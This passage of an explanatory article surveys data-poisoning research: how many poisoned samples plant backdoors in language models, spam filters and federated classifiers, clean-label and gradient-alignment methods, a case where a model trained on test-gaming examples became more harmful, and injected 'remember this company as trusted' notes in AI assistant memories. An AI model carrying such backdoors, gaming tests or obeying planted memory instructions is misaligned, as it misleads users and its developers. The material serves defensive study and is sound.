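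The formula for $v$ contains the batch size and the learning rate, and developers often change both when they train on more data. If they double the batch size and keep the learning rate the same, each fake moves $v$ half as far, so the attacker needs about twice as many. Many training schedules also lower the learning rate towards the end, so fakes used late in training have less effect.

The poison rate matters again if the model forgets between exposures. Many programs use weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. If the same 69 fakes are spread through a larger corpus, more steps pass between fakes, so $v$ shrinks further before the next one. A penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda v^2$ for large weights can also make the rate matter, but only if the program adds it to the average loss, in which case training ends at $v = re/(e+\lambda)$. If the program adds it to the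 total loss, training ends at $v = rk/(k+\lambda)$, which depends on the count instead.

A trigger may also occur naturally. If one honest trace in a thousand contains three taps, a corpus of 5,000 traces has about five that contradict the fakes, and a corpus of five million has about 5,000. A neural network also has no separate weight for the trigger. It detects the taps with parameters it also uses for ordinary movements, so training on clean samples can alter the backdoor.

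Adding clean samples can even strengthen the effect of fake ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They then retrained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the retraining data raised this figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

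Without the clean images of 0 to 4, the network could fit the false labels by associating them with either the patch or the low digits. Once the clean images were added, a low digit alone no longer predicted a false label. The patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the clean images, so adding them only affected how far the backdoor spread to other digits.

The effect was larger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers. They paired 5,000 of these lists with requests from a user called Michael and trained the original model on them. With only these lists, the model never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everybody else in English.

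They explain this with a linear model much like the one above, in which one feature stands for the task and another for the trigger. With $k$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean samples, the share of the planted behaviour that the trigger brings out is

$$\frac{1}{1 + c/k + c/(b + m\,n_c)}$$

The constants $b$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists changes to the task weight and the trigger weight, and $m$ ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. With the researchers' illustrative values, $b = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned samples give 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 matching clean ones. The number of poisoned samples, $k$, limits the result to $k/(k+c)$, however much clean data the developer adds.

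In the experiments, with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour the poison was meant to teach. The same proportion of poisoned samples could succeed in a large training set and fail completely in a small one.

The tests also confirm that training details matter. More clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch held less than one poisoned sample. When the researchers retrained all the parameters of another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, in most runs the backdoor appeared and then vanished in later passes through the data. It never appeared when they replaced the usual optimiser, AdamW, with plain gradient descent. AdamW scales each parameter's steps by the size of its recent gradients, which may let rare samples move a parameter further. Clarke and colleagues retrained only small models, so their results do not show how much clean data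 would strengthen a backdoor in pretraining.

### False labels and crafted samples

The fakes in the insurance example carry a false label, which creates the gap $r$ between what the ordinary features predict and what the model is trained to output. An attacker can make such samples without knowing anything about the model, but anyone who can judge the content can see that the label is wrong.

An attacker who expects somebody to check the labels can try correctly labelled samples, an approach called clean-label poisoning. Simply adding three taps to real jogging traces works badly as a backdoor because the ordinary features already predict jogging, so $r$ is close to zero and $v$ barely moves. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier solution for images, which weakens the natural features until the trigger becomes the easier clue. In the insurance case, the attacker would blur the rhythm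 of the running until the taps were the best remaining sign of jogging, while keeping the trace recognisable enough to pass inspection.

For a targeted error without a trigger, the attacker can use a feature collision. Suppose they want one particular recording of a fall, $x_t$, to count as sitting. They start with a real sitting trace $x_b$ and search for an altered version $x_p$ that solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2$$

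where $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal description of a trace. The first term brings the altered trace close to the fall in that description. The second keeps it close to the original sitting trace, so a person would still label it "sitting", and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. Training on enough of these traces teaches the model that this region of its internal description means sitting, and the fall lies in the same region. Goldblum and colleagues note that the method suits cases where a developer takes a ready-made network and retrains only its last layer, because $\phi$ then stays as the attacker expected. It often fails when the attacker does not know the network's design or training settings.

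A later method, gradient alignment, also works when a network learns from scratch. The attacker alters correctly labelled samples until their gradient points the same way as the gradient of the error they want:

$$\nabla_w\,\ell(x_p, y_p; w) \approx \nabla_w\,\ell(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; w)$$

Here $y_p$ is the crafted sample's correct label and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the false answer the attacker wants for $x_t$. Each training step that fits the crafted samples also moves the model towards the false answer, although that answer never appears in the corpus. Goldblum and colleagues report that the method worked against Google's commercial service for training image classifiers. The attacker has to train substitute models to compute the gradients, so the attack takes far more skill and computing than changing a label.

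Correctly labelled samples can also cause general damage, sometimes without the attacker having to compute anything. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of junk mail. The attacker sends junk mail full of words that people use in ordinary email. Recipients correctly mark it as spam, and the filter starts to count those words against genuine messages. The attacker can choose words to match the victim's mail if they have seen some of it, or use a whole dictionary if they have not.

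Checking content against labels would catch the false sevens and the sitting "joggers", but it would miss the junk mail. It would also miss the number lists that taught a model to answer Michael in German, since none of them contained a German word. Earlier research found that hidden signals like these transfer only between models that share the same starting parameters, so an attacker would need a copy of the model the developer is about to train. That copy is easy to get when the developer starts from a public model.

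## How much contamination is needed to change a model's behaviour?

Researchers have planted a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, in a language model by poisoning 0.00016% of its training data. In another experiment, mislabelling about 4% of the training images lowered overall accuracy by only four percentage points. The attackers' goals account for much of the difference. The share of data poisoned matters most when the goal is to lower overall accuracy, while the number of poisoned examples has been the better guide to whether a backdoor will work.

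### Ruining a spam filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, measured how much hostile mail it takes to make SpamBayes useless. They imagined an office that regularly retrains the filter on everyone's incoming messages. An attacker can write anything in the body of a message, but the office always labels the message as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). If a share $s$ of the spam in the training set and a share $h$ of the legitimate messages contain the word, the score is

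$$P(w) = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

The filter moves the scores of rarely seen words slightly towards a neutral value. It then combines the most informative scores in a message and labels the message legitimate, unsure or spam.

Researchers trained the spam filter SpamBayes on 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. They then added attack messages that each contained either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words from online discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it.

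The formula explains why so few were enough. Take a word that appears in ten of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam. Its score starts at 0, and after the attack it is

$$\frac{101/5101}{101/5101 + 10/5000} \approx 0.91$$

Most words are rare, so a word's score usually depends on only a handful of messages, which 101 fakes can outweigh. The attacker needs more fakes as the training set grows. In a training set ten times larger, the same word would appear in about 100 legitimate messages, and 101 fakes would raise its score only to 0.50.

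The 1% figure also understates the attack's size, because every attack message was huge. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of messages, the attack contained between 6.4 and 7 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1% it would contain a little over three times as many, or about three quarters of the training text. A limit on message length would have stopped this version of the attack. The researchers' own defence also greatly reduced the damage. It adds each message to a small training set and rejects the message if the filter gets much worse.

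They also tested a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker correctly guessed 30% of the words in the expected message, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the 20 messages they tried. The targeted attack took more messages than the general one, but each could be far shorter.

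### Mislabelled photographs in federated learning

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided 50,000 small photographs equally among 50 simulated clients. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes of object. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients at random and averaged their models. Hostile clients relabelled all their dog photographs as cats and otherwise followed the training program.

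Without an attack, the shared model recognised about 69% of the dogs in the test set. One hostile client in 50 made no difference. The figure fell by 8 percentage points when 10% of clients were hostile, by 25 points at 20% and by about 50 points at 30%. At 40%, the model recognised no dogs.

Those are shares of clients, and the share of mislabelled images was much lower. Each client held 1,000 photographs, about 100 of them of dogs, so 20 hostile clients mislabelled about 2,000 images, which was 40% of the dog photographs but only 4% of all images.

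Overall accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4% in the same experiment. Dogs made up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by about seven points. The model probably offset some of that loss by misclassifying fewer cats. The attack therefore belongs with those that cause targeted errors, and its effect on overall accuracy is weak evidence of how much poison would ruin a model for every class.

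The timing of the attack also mattered. In runs where hostile clients joined only from round 75, the final shared model recognised 57.5% of dogs if at least one hostile client took part in the last round, and 73.1% if none did. With five hostile clients among 50, a round of five has about a 42% chance of including at least one. The same poison rate could therefore give quite different results depending on one draw, though results would vary much less in a system that averages thousands of phones per round.

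### Realistic numbers of hostile phones

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected in *Back to the Drawing Board* that earlier work on federated learning let the attacker control up to 25% of clients. For Google's Android keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. They tested stronger attacks than earlier researchers had, with much smaller shares of clients under the attacker's control.

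Their data-poisoning attack tunes the number of false labels on each hostile device. More false labels make the update larger and more harmful, but a server that screens updates is also more likely to reject it. Their model-poisoning attack trains the model to do worse on honest samples, without using false data, and then adjusts the size of the update to get past the server's checks. The table gives the shared model's accuracy when the server averages the updates without screening them.

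| Dataset | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | Tampered updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The researchers concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice. Their results support this for false data, which lowered accuracy by at most two points when it came from a tenth of a percent of users, equivalent to a million of the keyboard's phones. But tampered updates from a tenth as many devices lowered accuracy by ten points on handwriting and nine on shopping records, which users would notice.

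Simple defences removed most of this damage. One shrinks any update above a fixed size to that size before averaging. With such defences, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of devices were hostile. Limiting how many samples each device can contribute was also very effective against false data. In small federations of up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, data poisoning failed even against plain averaging.

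Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a common benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences for federated learning, because researchers had mostly tested defences against a few attacks under inconsistent conditions. One of the attacks, "A Little Is Enough", helps explain why the hostile share matters so much. It targets servers that take the median of each parameter, a method that ignores extreme values. The hostile clients all submit the same slightly shifted value, and this value becomes the median if enough honest clients' values lie even further out to complete a majority.

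An attack that works when a quarter of the clients are hostile can shift updates very little when only 1% are. With 1,000 clients, 250 hostile ones need 251 of the 750 honest clients to send updates further from the mean than theirs, which makes a majority of 501. If honest updates follow a normal distribution, the hostile clients can shift their updates by up to 0.43 standard deviations. Ten hostile clients would need 491 of the 990 honest ones, which limits the shift to 0.01 standard deviations.

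Research on centrally collected data has not found a standard amount of contamination that causes general damage either. In tests by Shahid and colleagues and by Khan and Abusaqer, flipping 5% of labels caused losses ranging from less than one percentage point to 17.

### 250 documents in pretraining

Language models first learn from a huge corpus of general text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of this corpus, and one earlier study let the attacker poison 0.1% of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, however large the corpus was.

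The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

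Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short made-up string) and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To test it, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly garbled.

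The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The researchers tested no number in between, so 250 is enough for this backdoor but may not be the minimum.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the backdoor had required the same 0.0035% at every size, poisoning the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, would have taken about 5,400 documents. At the 0.1% that the earlier study assumed, it would have taken about 155,000.

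Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean text. The attack still worked about equally well in the runs that held model size constant and used half or double the usual amount of clean text, which is partial evidence against this explanation. But those runs cover only a fourfold range of clean text, compared with more than twentyfold across the main experiment.

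Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from partway through its training. They resumed training with text that switched from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. Over 300 training steps, they varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that saw the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate. Accuracy on seven standard tests of language ability changed by at most one percentage point in the one poisoned model they checked.

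The number of poisoned samples needed was not quite constant, however. When the researchers put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack required more of them in total. When batches consisted entirely of poison, the attack took about four batches to succeed. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so the model had seen roughly 4,100 poisoned samples but adjusted its parameters only about four times. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments. If so, scattering poisoned documents across the web would make each one more effective, because few would land in the same batch.

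Souly and colleagues did not test whether complex behaviours need more documents than gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. Most attackers would want something subtler, such as insecure code or harmful actions by an AI agent. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough to poison a leading model is an extrapolation. The study also did not show an attack that lasts through the further training a commercial model receives.

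### Under a hundred samples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller stage of training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Each poisoned sample was a harmful question containing the trigger, followed by a compliant answer. For each of these, the researchers added a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The remaining samples were harmless instructions.

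The poison count again determined the result. The researchers fitted a curve to the attack success rate for a training set of $n$ samples with $k$ of them poisoned:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

According to the fitted curve, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points, so the curve is unreliable outside the range they tested.

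They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The learning rate had a much bigger effect than the amount of clean data. In the sets of 1,000, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned samples needed from 90 to 20. The position of the poisoned samples also mattered. With a constant learning rate, about 100 poisoned samples at the very end of Llama's fine-tuning were effective, but when the learning rate fell steadily during training, poison at the end mostly failed because by then each sample hardly changed the parameters.

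An attacker usually can't choose any of these settings, and normally wouldn't supply the matching refusals, which taught the model to comply only when the trigger was present. A developer's own safety training might provide similar examples, but in a corpus without them the attack could need a different number of samples.

### False medical articles

False claims are harder to classify than gibberish. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) added invented medical articles to The Pile, a public training corpus, and tested whether models trained on it produced more harmful medical text. The attack needed no secret trigger, so an ordinary patient asking about a vaccine could receive a false answer.

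In their lowest-dose run, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of a 4-billion-parameter model's 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. According to the passage of their paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. A commercial chatbot wrote the articles, and the team reports paying less than $100 for 50,000 of them, so 2,000 would have cost under $4.

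To measure harm, the researchers had the models complete short openings about medical subjects, and people read hundreds of the completions. The increase in harmful completions is far smaller than the near-total control of a model's behaviour that backdoor studies report. But an ordinary evaluation would have missed it, since the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

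The 0.001% figure is also a misleading measure of the attacker's effort, because the false articles competed mainly with genuine text about vaccines and made up a larger share of the vaccine text than of the whole corpus. The researchers counted how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of particular drugs were among the rarest. An attacker would probably need fewer articles to spread a false claim about an obscure drug than one about high blood pressure.

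### When the dose depends on the clean data

Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where it determined whether the poisoning worked. Their model learned to answer Michael in German only after they added ordinary number lists to the training data. In one series, they kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The model answered Michael in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never when all of them were. Without clean data, even 100,000 poisoned lists, twenty times the original number, produced at most 4% German answers.

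Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, did learn the behaviour from poison alone, but only with about 50,000 or more poisoned lists. Adding clean data reduced the number the attacker needed.

The effect also appeared with data whose connection to the planted behaviour is easier to see. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on outdated names for American birds could make it talk like someone from the 19th century in general. Clarke and colleagues attached the name Michael to 600 such examples. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B took on the old-fashioned persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With the same kind of mixture, Gemma showed the persona 7.7% of the time when trained on 100 poisoned examples, compared with 77.3% for 600.

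A third experiment is more worrying for developers, because the trigger was an instruction used as a safety measure. Some developers train models on examples of cheating that include an instruction to cheat, hoping that the model will then cheat only when told to. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 such examples, in which the model gamed a test it was supposed to pass. Under the same instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were then harmful or hostile, up from 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers under a normal instruction, leaving only 194 examples of cheating, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under the normal instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

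The clean data has to resemble the poison for this to happen. Replacing the honest answers with general instructions lowered the 15.7% to 9.7%, and using school mathematics problems instead lowered it to 6.0%. In the German experiment, replacing the clean number lists with general instructions removed the effect entirely.

A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong with it. This finding contradicts Souly and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because the experiments differed. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that displayed the planted behaviour openly, always mixed with plenty of clean text, whereas Clarke and colleagues mostly used poison that carried the behaviour only indirectly, and they reduced the clean data to zero.

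### Why no single threshold exists

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends on the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that ruining a model's accuracy takes 1% of a corpus and planting a backdoor takes 250 samples. In a corpus of 25,000 samples, both attacks need 250. In a smaller corpus, general damage takes fewer samples than a backdoor, but in a corpus of a billion it takes ten million, while the backdoor still takes 250. Web-scale corpora would therefore be much better protected against general damage than against backdoors.

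In a corpus as small as WISDM, 250 fakes would mean a poison rate of 4.4%. At that size, it makes little difference to the defender whether an attack needs a fixed rate or a fixed count. There is also no good reason to expect the figure of 250 to hold for a small network trained on motion data. The one experiment on such data described earlier, by Briston and colleagues, succeeded with 10% of the samples poisoned, which doesn't show how much less would have been enough.

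The amount of poison needed also depends on the training stage. Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 documents in pretraining but fewer than 100 samples when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the two backdoors also differed. Training on human ratings can be harder to poison. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the ratings failed to plant a backdoor that works on any request. Those ratings trained a second model to predict what people prefer, so the poison affected the language model only indirectly. Hillel and colleagues shifted a model's choice of financial headlines with 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones (about 1%), but they wanted a much narrower change and trained on the ratings differently.

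The answer also depends on what is measured. Tolpegin and colleagues' attack with 40% of clients did little damage to overall accuracy but stopped the model recognising dogs altogether. The poisoned emails used against the spam filter made up 1% of the training messages but about 75% of the words. Backdoor studies also have to decide what counts as success. A customer cheating an insurer might need the trigger to work nearly every time, while someone spreading a false claim about vaccines could be satisfied with a few percent more bad answers among millions of users.

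### The doses side by side

The effects below are measured on different scales. Each row gives the amount of contamination the researchers tested, which may be more than the attack needed.

| Study | Model | Goal | Rate | Count | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Spam filter | Lower accuracy | 1% of messages, about 75% of words | 101 messages | Filter no longer worth using |
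| Tolpegin and colleagues | Image classifier, federated | Targeted error | 40% of clients, about 4% of images | 20 clients, about 2,000 images | Dogs recognised: 69% to 0%; overall accuracy: 78.3% to 74.4% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, false data | Handwriting classifier, federated | Lower accuracy | 0.1% of devices | 1 million phones in a system of a billion | Accuracy: 83.4% to 81.4% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, tampered updates | Handwriting classifier, federated | Lower accuracy | 0.01% of devices | 100,000 phones in a system of a billion | Accuracy: 83.4% to 73.4% |
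| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Language models, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Backdoor: gibberish | 0.00016% of tokens in the largest run | 250 documents | Worked at every size; 100 documents failed |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Backdoor: answers in German | From 5–9% down to 0.05–0.09% of samples | 50 to 90 samples | Attack success rate above 80% |
| Alber and colleagues | Language model, 4 billion parameters | False claims about vaccines | 0.001% of tokens | 2,000 articles | 4.8% more harmful content |
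| Clarke and colleagues, number lists | Qwen3-8B | Backdoor: answers in German | 4.8% of samples | 5,000 lists | Attack success rate 72%; 0% without clean data |
| Clarke and colleagues, bird names | Qwen3-8B | Backdoor: 19th-century persona | 2.9% of samples | 600 examples | Attack success rate 71.9%; 8.1% without clean data |
| Clarke and colleagues, cheating | Qwen3-8B | Backdoor: harmful answers | 20% of samples | 194 examples | Harmful answers: 15.7%; 6.7% when all 970 examples were poisoned |

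## How does an attack on the device's own retraining step differ?

An attacker who wants to corrupt somebody's personal model can poison the shared corpus before the user downloads the shared model, or poison the user's own data before the device retrains on it. Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues consider the user's own data much better protected. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A user's own samples stay on the user's device.
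2. An outsider can change those samples only by gaining access to the device.
3. Someone who wants to corrupt many personal models must therefore break into many devices, one at a time.

They apply the first two steps to poisoning and the third to data theft, noting that a thief would have to break into millions of devices instead of one cloud service. The third step also applies to poisoning if the first two hold.

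The first premise holds by design, because in their scheme neither the samples nor the personal model leaves the device. The second depends on where the samples come from. It looks sound for activity recognition, where the readings come from the phone's own accelerometer and the labels from its owner, but it assumes that the owner is the victim. The insurance customer who wants three taps to count as jogging already holds the phone, and can poison the samples by tapping it while sitting still and labelling the readings as jogging.

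### What one fake sample does in each place

In the WISDM tests, the researchers used up to 60% of a person's traces, or about 90 on average, for local retraining. One fake among 90 traces is 1.1% of the data, compared with 0.02% of the whole dataset of 5,418 traces, so it has about 60 times the weight on the device. For untargeted poisoning at a rate of 5%, an attacker would have to add 285 fakes to the shared corpus but only five to one person's traces.

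The training settings matter more for a backdoor. Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues trained the shared model with a learning rate of 0.05 on all its training traces at once, about 4,200 of them. They trained personal models with a learning rate of 0.001, one trace at a time. Both kinds of training could run for 1,000 passes through the data. In the linear model of the three-tap backdoor, where the trigger weight $v$ has to rise from 0 past one half, a single fake on the device gives after $m$ passes

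$$v = 1-(1-0.001)^m$$

which passes one half after 693 passes. With $k$ fakes in the shared corpus, 1,000 passes give

$$v \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{0.05\,k}{4200}\right)^{1000}$$

and $k$ has to be about 60. The real network is not linear, and the researchers' program stopped early when accuracy no longer improved, so one fake might not be enough in practice. The ratio of 60 to 1 is more informative than either number.

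Sixty fakes in the shared corpus are less than half of what an average volunteer contributed, and they would reach everybody who downloads the model. Once an app has more than about 60 users, poisoning the corpus takes fewer fakes per victim than poisoning each phone separately, even if breaking into the phones took no effort. Local poisoning suits an attacker targeting one particular person.

| | Shared corpus | The device's own data |
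|---|---|---|
| Access | Volunteer, or publish where developers collect data | Get into the device, or supply content that it trains on |
| Cost per victim | Falls as more people use the model | One break-in each, or very little if an email or web page is enough |
| Reach | Everyone who downloads the shared model | One user, unless the device sends updates back |
| Weight of one fake in WISDM | 0.02% | 1.1% |
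| Who could notice | The developer, who can compare contributors | The user, or software on the device |

Keeping local data private also prevents anyone else from checking it. Users may notice general damage, because the phone keeps asking them to confirm its predictions, but it would be hard to measure with software on the device. The researchers set aside a fifth of each person's traces for testing, about 30. If a model is right 90% of the time, its accuracy measured on 30 traces has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so a five-point loss could easily be mistaken for chance variation. This test would not detect a backdoor.

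An intruder with full control of a phone also has little reason to poison its training data, since they could replace the personal model. Local poisoning is a more serious threat when an attacker can reach the data without breaking into the device.

### Data that other people write

Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues' second application, sorting a user's documents by topic, is such a case. Their examples of personal text are web pages, documents, e-books and emails, most of which other people write. Anyone who emails the user adds a sample to the local data.

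Spam filters have always worked this way. Nelson and colleagues modelled an office that pooled everyone's mail. They expected their attacks to work about equally well on a filter trained for one person, but did not test this. They also considered how hostile messages would get into the training data under different retraining practices. A filter that retrains on all incoming mail will include them. A user who labels mail by hand will mark them as spam, which is the label the attack needs. If the filter retrains only on its own mistakes, the attacker can try to write messages that it misclassifies.

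If attack emails making up 1% of the training messages would ruin a personal filter, as they did the office filter, an attacker would need about ten emails to ruin one trained on 1,000 messages. The attacker could send the same ten to any number of people. To block one expected message, such as a rival's bid, the attacker needs some knowledge of the victim's mail. This attack succeeded up to 90% of the time when the attacker knew most of the words in the message.

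### Planting a browsing history

Recommendation services personalise results using what each user has watched, searched for or looked at. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, showed that a web page can add false entries to this history. Hidden code in the page makes the visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in, and that site records them as the visitor's own actions. On YouTube, the code sent one request to report that the visitor had started a video and another to report that they had watched it for a long time.

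The researchers first tested the attack on new accounts. For each of 100 popular channels, they planted a viewing history and checked the suggestions beside 114 other videos, and videos from the promoted channel appeared every time. They then tried to promote one moderately popular channel to 22 volunteers who had long viewing histories. Fourteen of them saw it suggested beside all three videos they chose to watch. In the ten accounts that the researchers could examine, the attack tended to be less effective when the history was longer, as expected if genuine entries dilute the false ones. But the relationship was weak, and the attack still worked almost 80% of the time on an account with nearly 3,500 viewings.

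On Google, planted searches moved 44% of the targeted pages higher when those pages were already on the first page but not at the top. The effect lasted at most four searches or ten minutes. A version of the attack meant to last raised only 17% of such pages, and genuine history interfered with it more. The researchers then repeated attacks that had worked on new accounts on ten volunteers' accounts, where 97% of the short-lived attacks still worked but only 78% of the lasting ones did.

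The Amazon experiment bears most directly on the device-access argument because a remote web page changed data on the user's device without any break-in. Amazon kept the browsing history it used for recommendations in cookies, small files in the visitor's own browser. The researchers tried to promote 3,200 best-selling products, and about 78% of them appeared among the recommendations on the user's Amazon homepage.

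These services fed each person's history into a common algorithm and did not retrain a model on the user's device. The results date from 2013. Xing and colleagues also called their particular attacks fragile, because a site can block forged requests by requiring a token that only its own pages supply. Requiring the token would also stop the site from collecting data about its users on other websites, so the site has a commercial reason not to do it.

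### Faces that the phone learns

Face-recognition systems store a template, a set of numerical descriptions of the owner's face. Some add new images after successful logins so that the template adjusts to changes such as beards, glasses and ageing. Apple keeps its templates in protected hardware, where an attacker cannot edit them directly. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) describes how an attacker could change a template by showing faces to the camera.

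The attacker starts with one photograph of the victim and computes a pattern for a coloured spectacle frame. When the attacker wears the frame, the recognition network's output for their face is close enough to its output for the victim's face to pass. The system accepts the image and adds it to the victim's template, which widens the range of accepted faces towards the attacker's. The next frame can therefore disguise the attacker a little less. After enough rounds, the attacker's bare face works as a backdoor trigger and the system accepts it, while the victim can still log in as before.

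The researchers simulated this with 1,000 pairs of people from a public photograph collection, drawing the frames on by computer. Each template began with ten images. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's bare-faced images. An attacker who knew the recognition network succeeded in over 70% of cases within ten attempts, while one who had to plan the attack on a different network succeeded in about 15%.

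The attack's success depended heavily on how the system compared faces. When it compared a new face with the average of all stored images, one fake image was enough in only 1% to 4% of cases, because the genuine images diluted the fake. That rose to 38% to 61% when the system used only the most similar stored image, which removes this dilution.

Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a defence that checks whether successive updates all shift the template in the same direction, as fakes do when they move it towards the attacker. By the second fake image, the check had caught more than 99% of attacks, but it also wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of genuine updates. Biggio and colleagues (2012) had already described this conflict in a study of self-updating face templates, where a system becomes less secure the better it adapts to change.

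The assumption that an attacker needs access to the device is closer to true here than it is for email or web pages. The attacker must stand in front of the victim's device several times without the victim noticing, though they don't need access to the stored template.

### False memories in AI assistants

Many AI assistants save notes about a user, such as preferences and current projects, for later conversations. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system searches its notes for anything relevant to a new request, puts what it finds before the request, and writes new notes when the session ends. A false note changes what the model reads but not its parameters, so planting one is not data poisoning in the strict sense. It still tests the second premise, because the notes are personal data and outsiders can write to them.

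Companies are already trying to plant promotional notes in the memories of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and free software exists for adding such buttons to a website. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded, but reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

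*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such an attack works. The researchers hid instructions in ordinary documents, including news articles, code and legal filings, and gave them to six assistants based on models current in spring 2026. The attacker could not see or edit the user's memory and took no part in later conversations. The researchers developed one reusable text for each memory set-up, into which an attacker can insert any false claim about the user.

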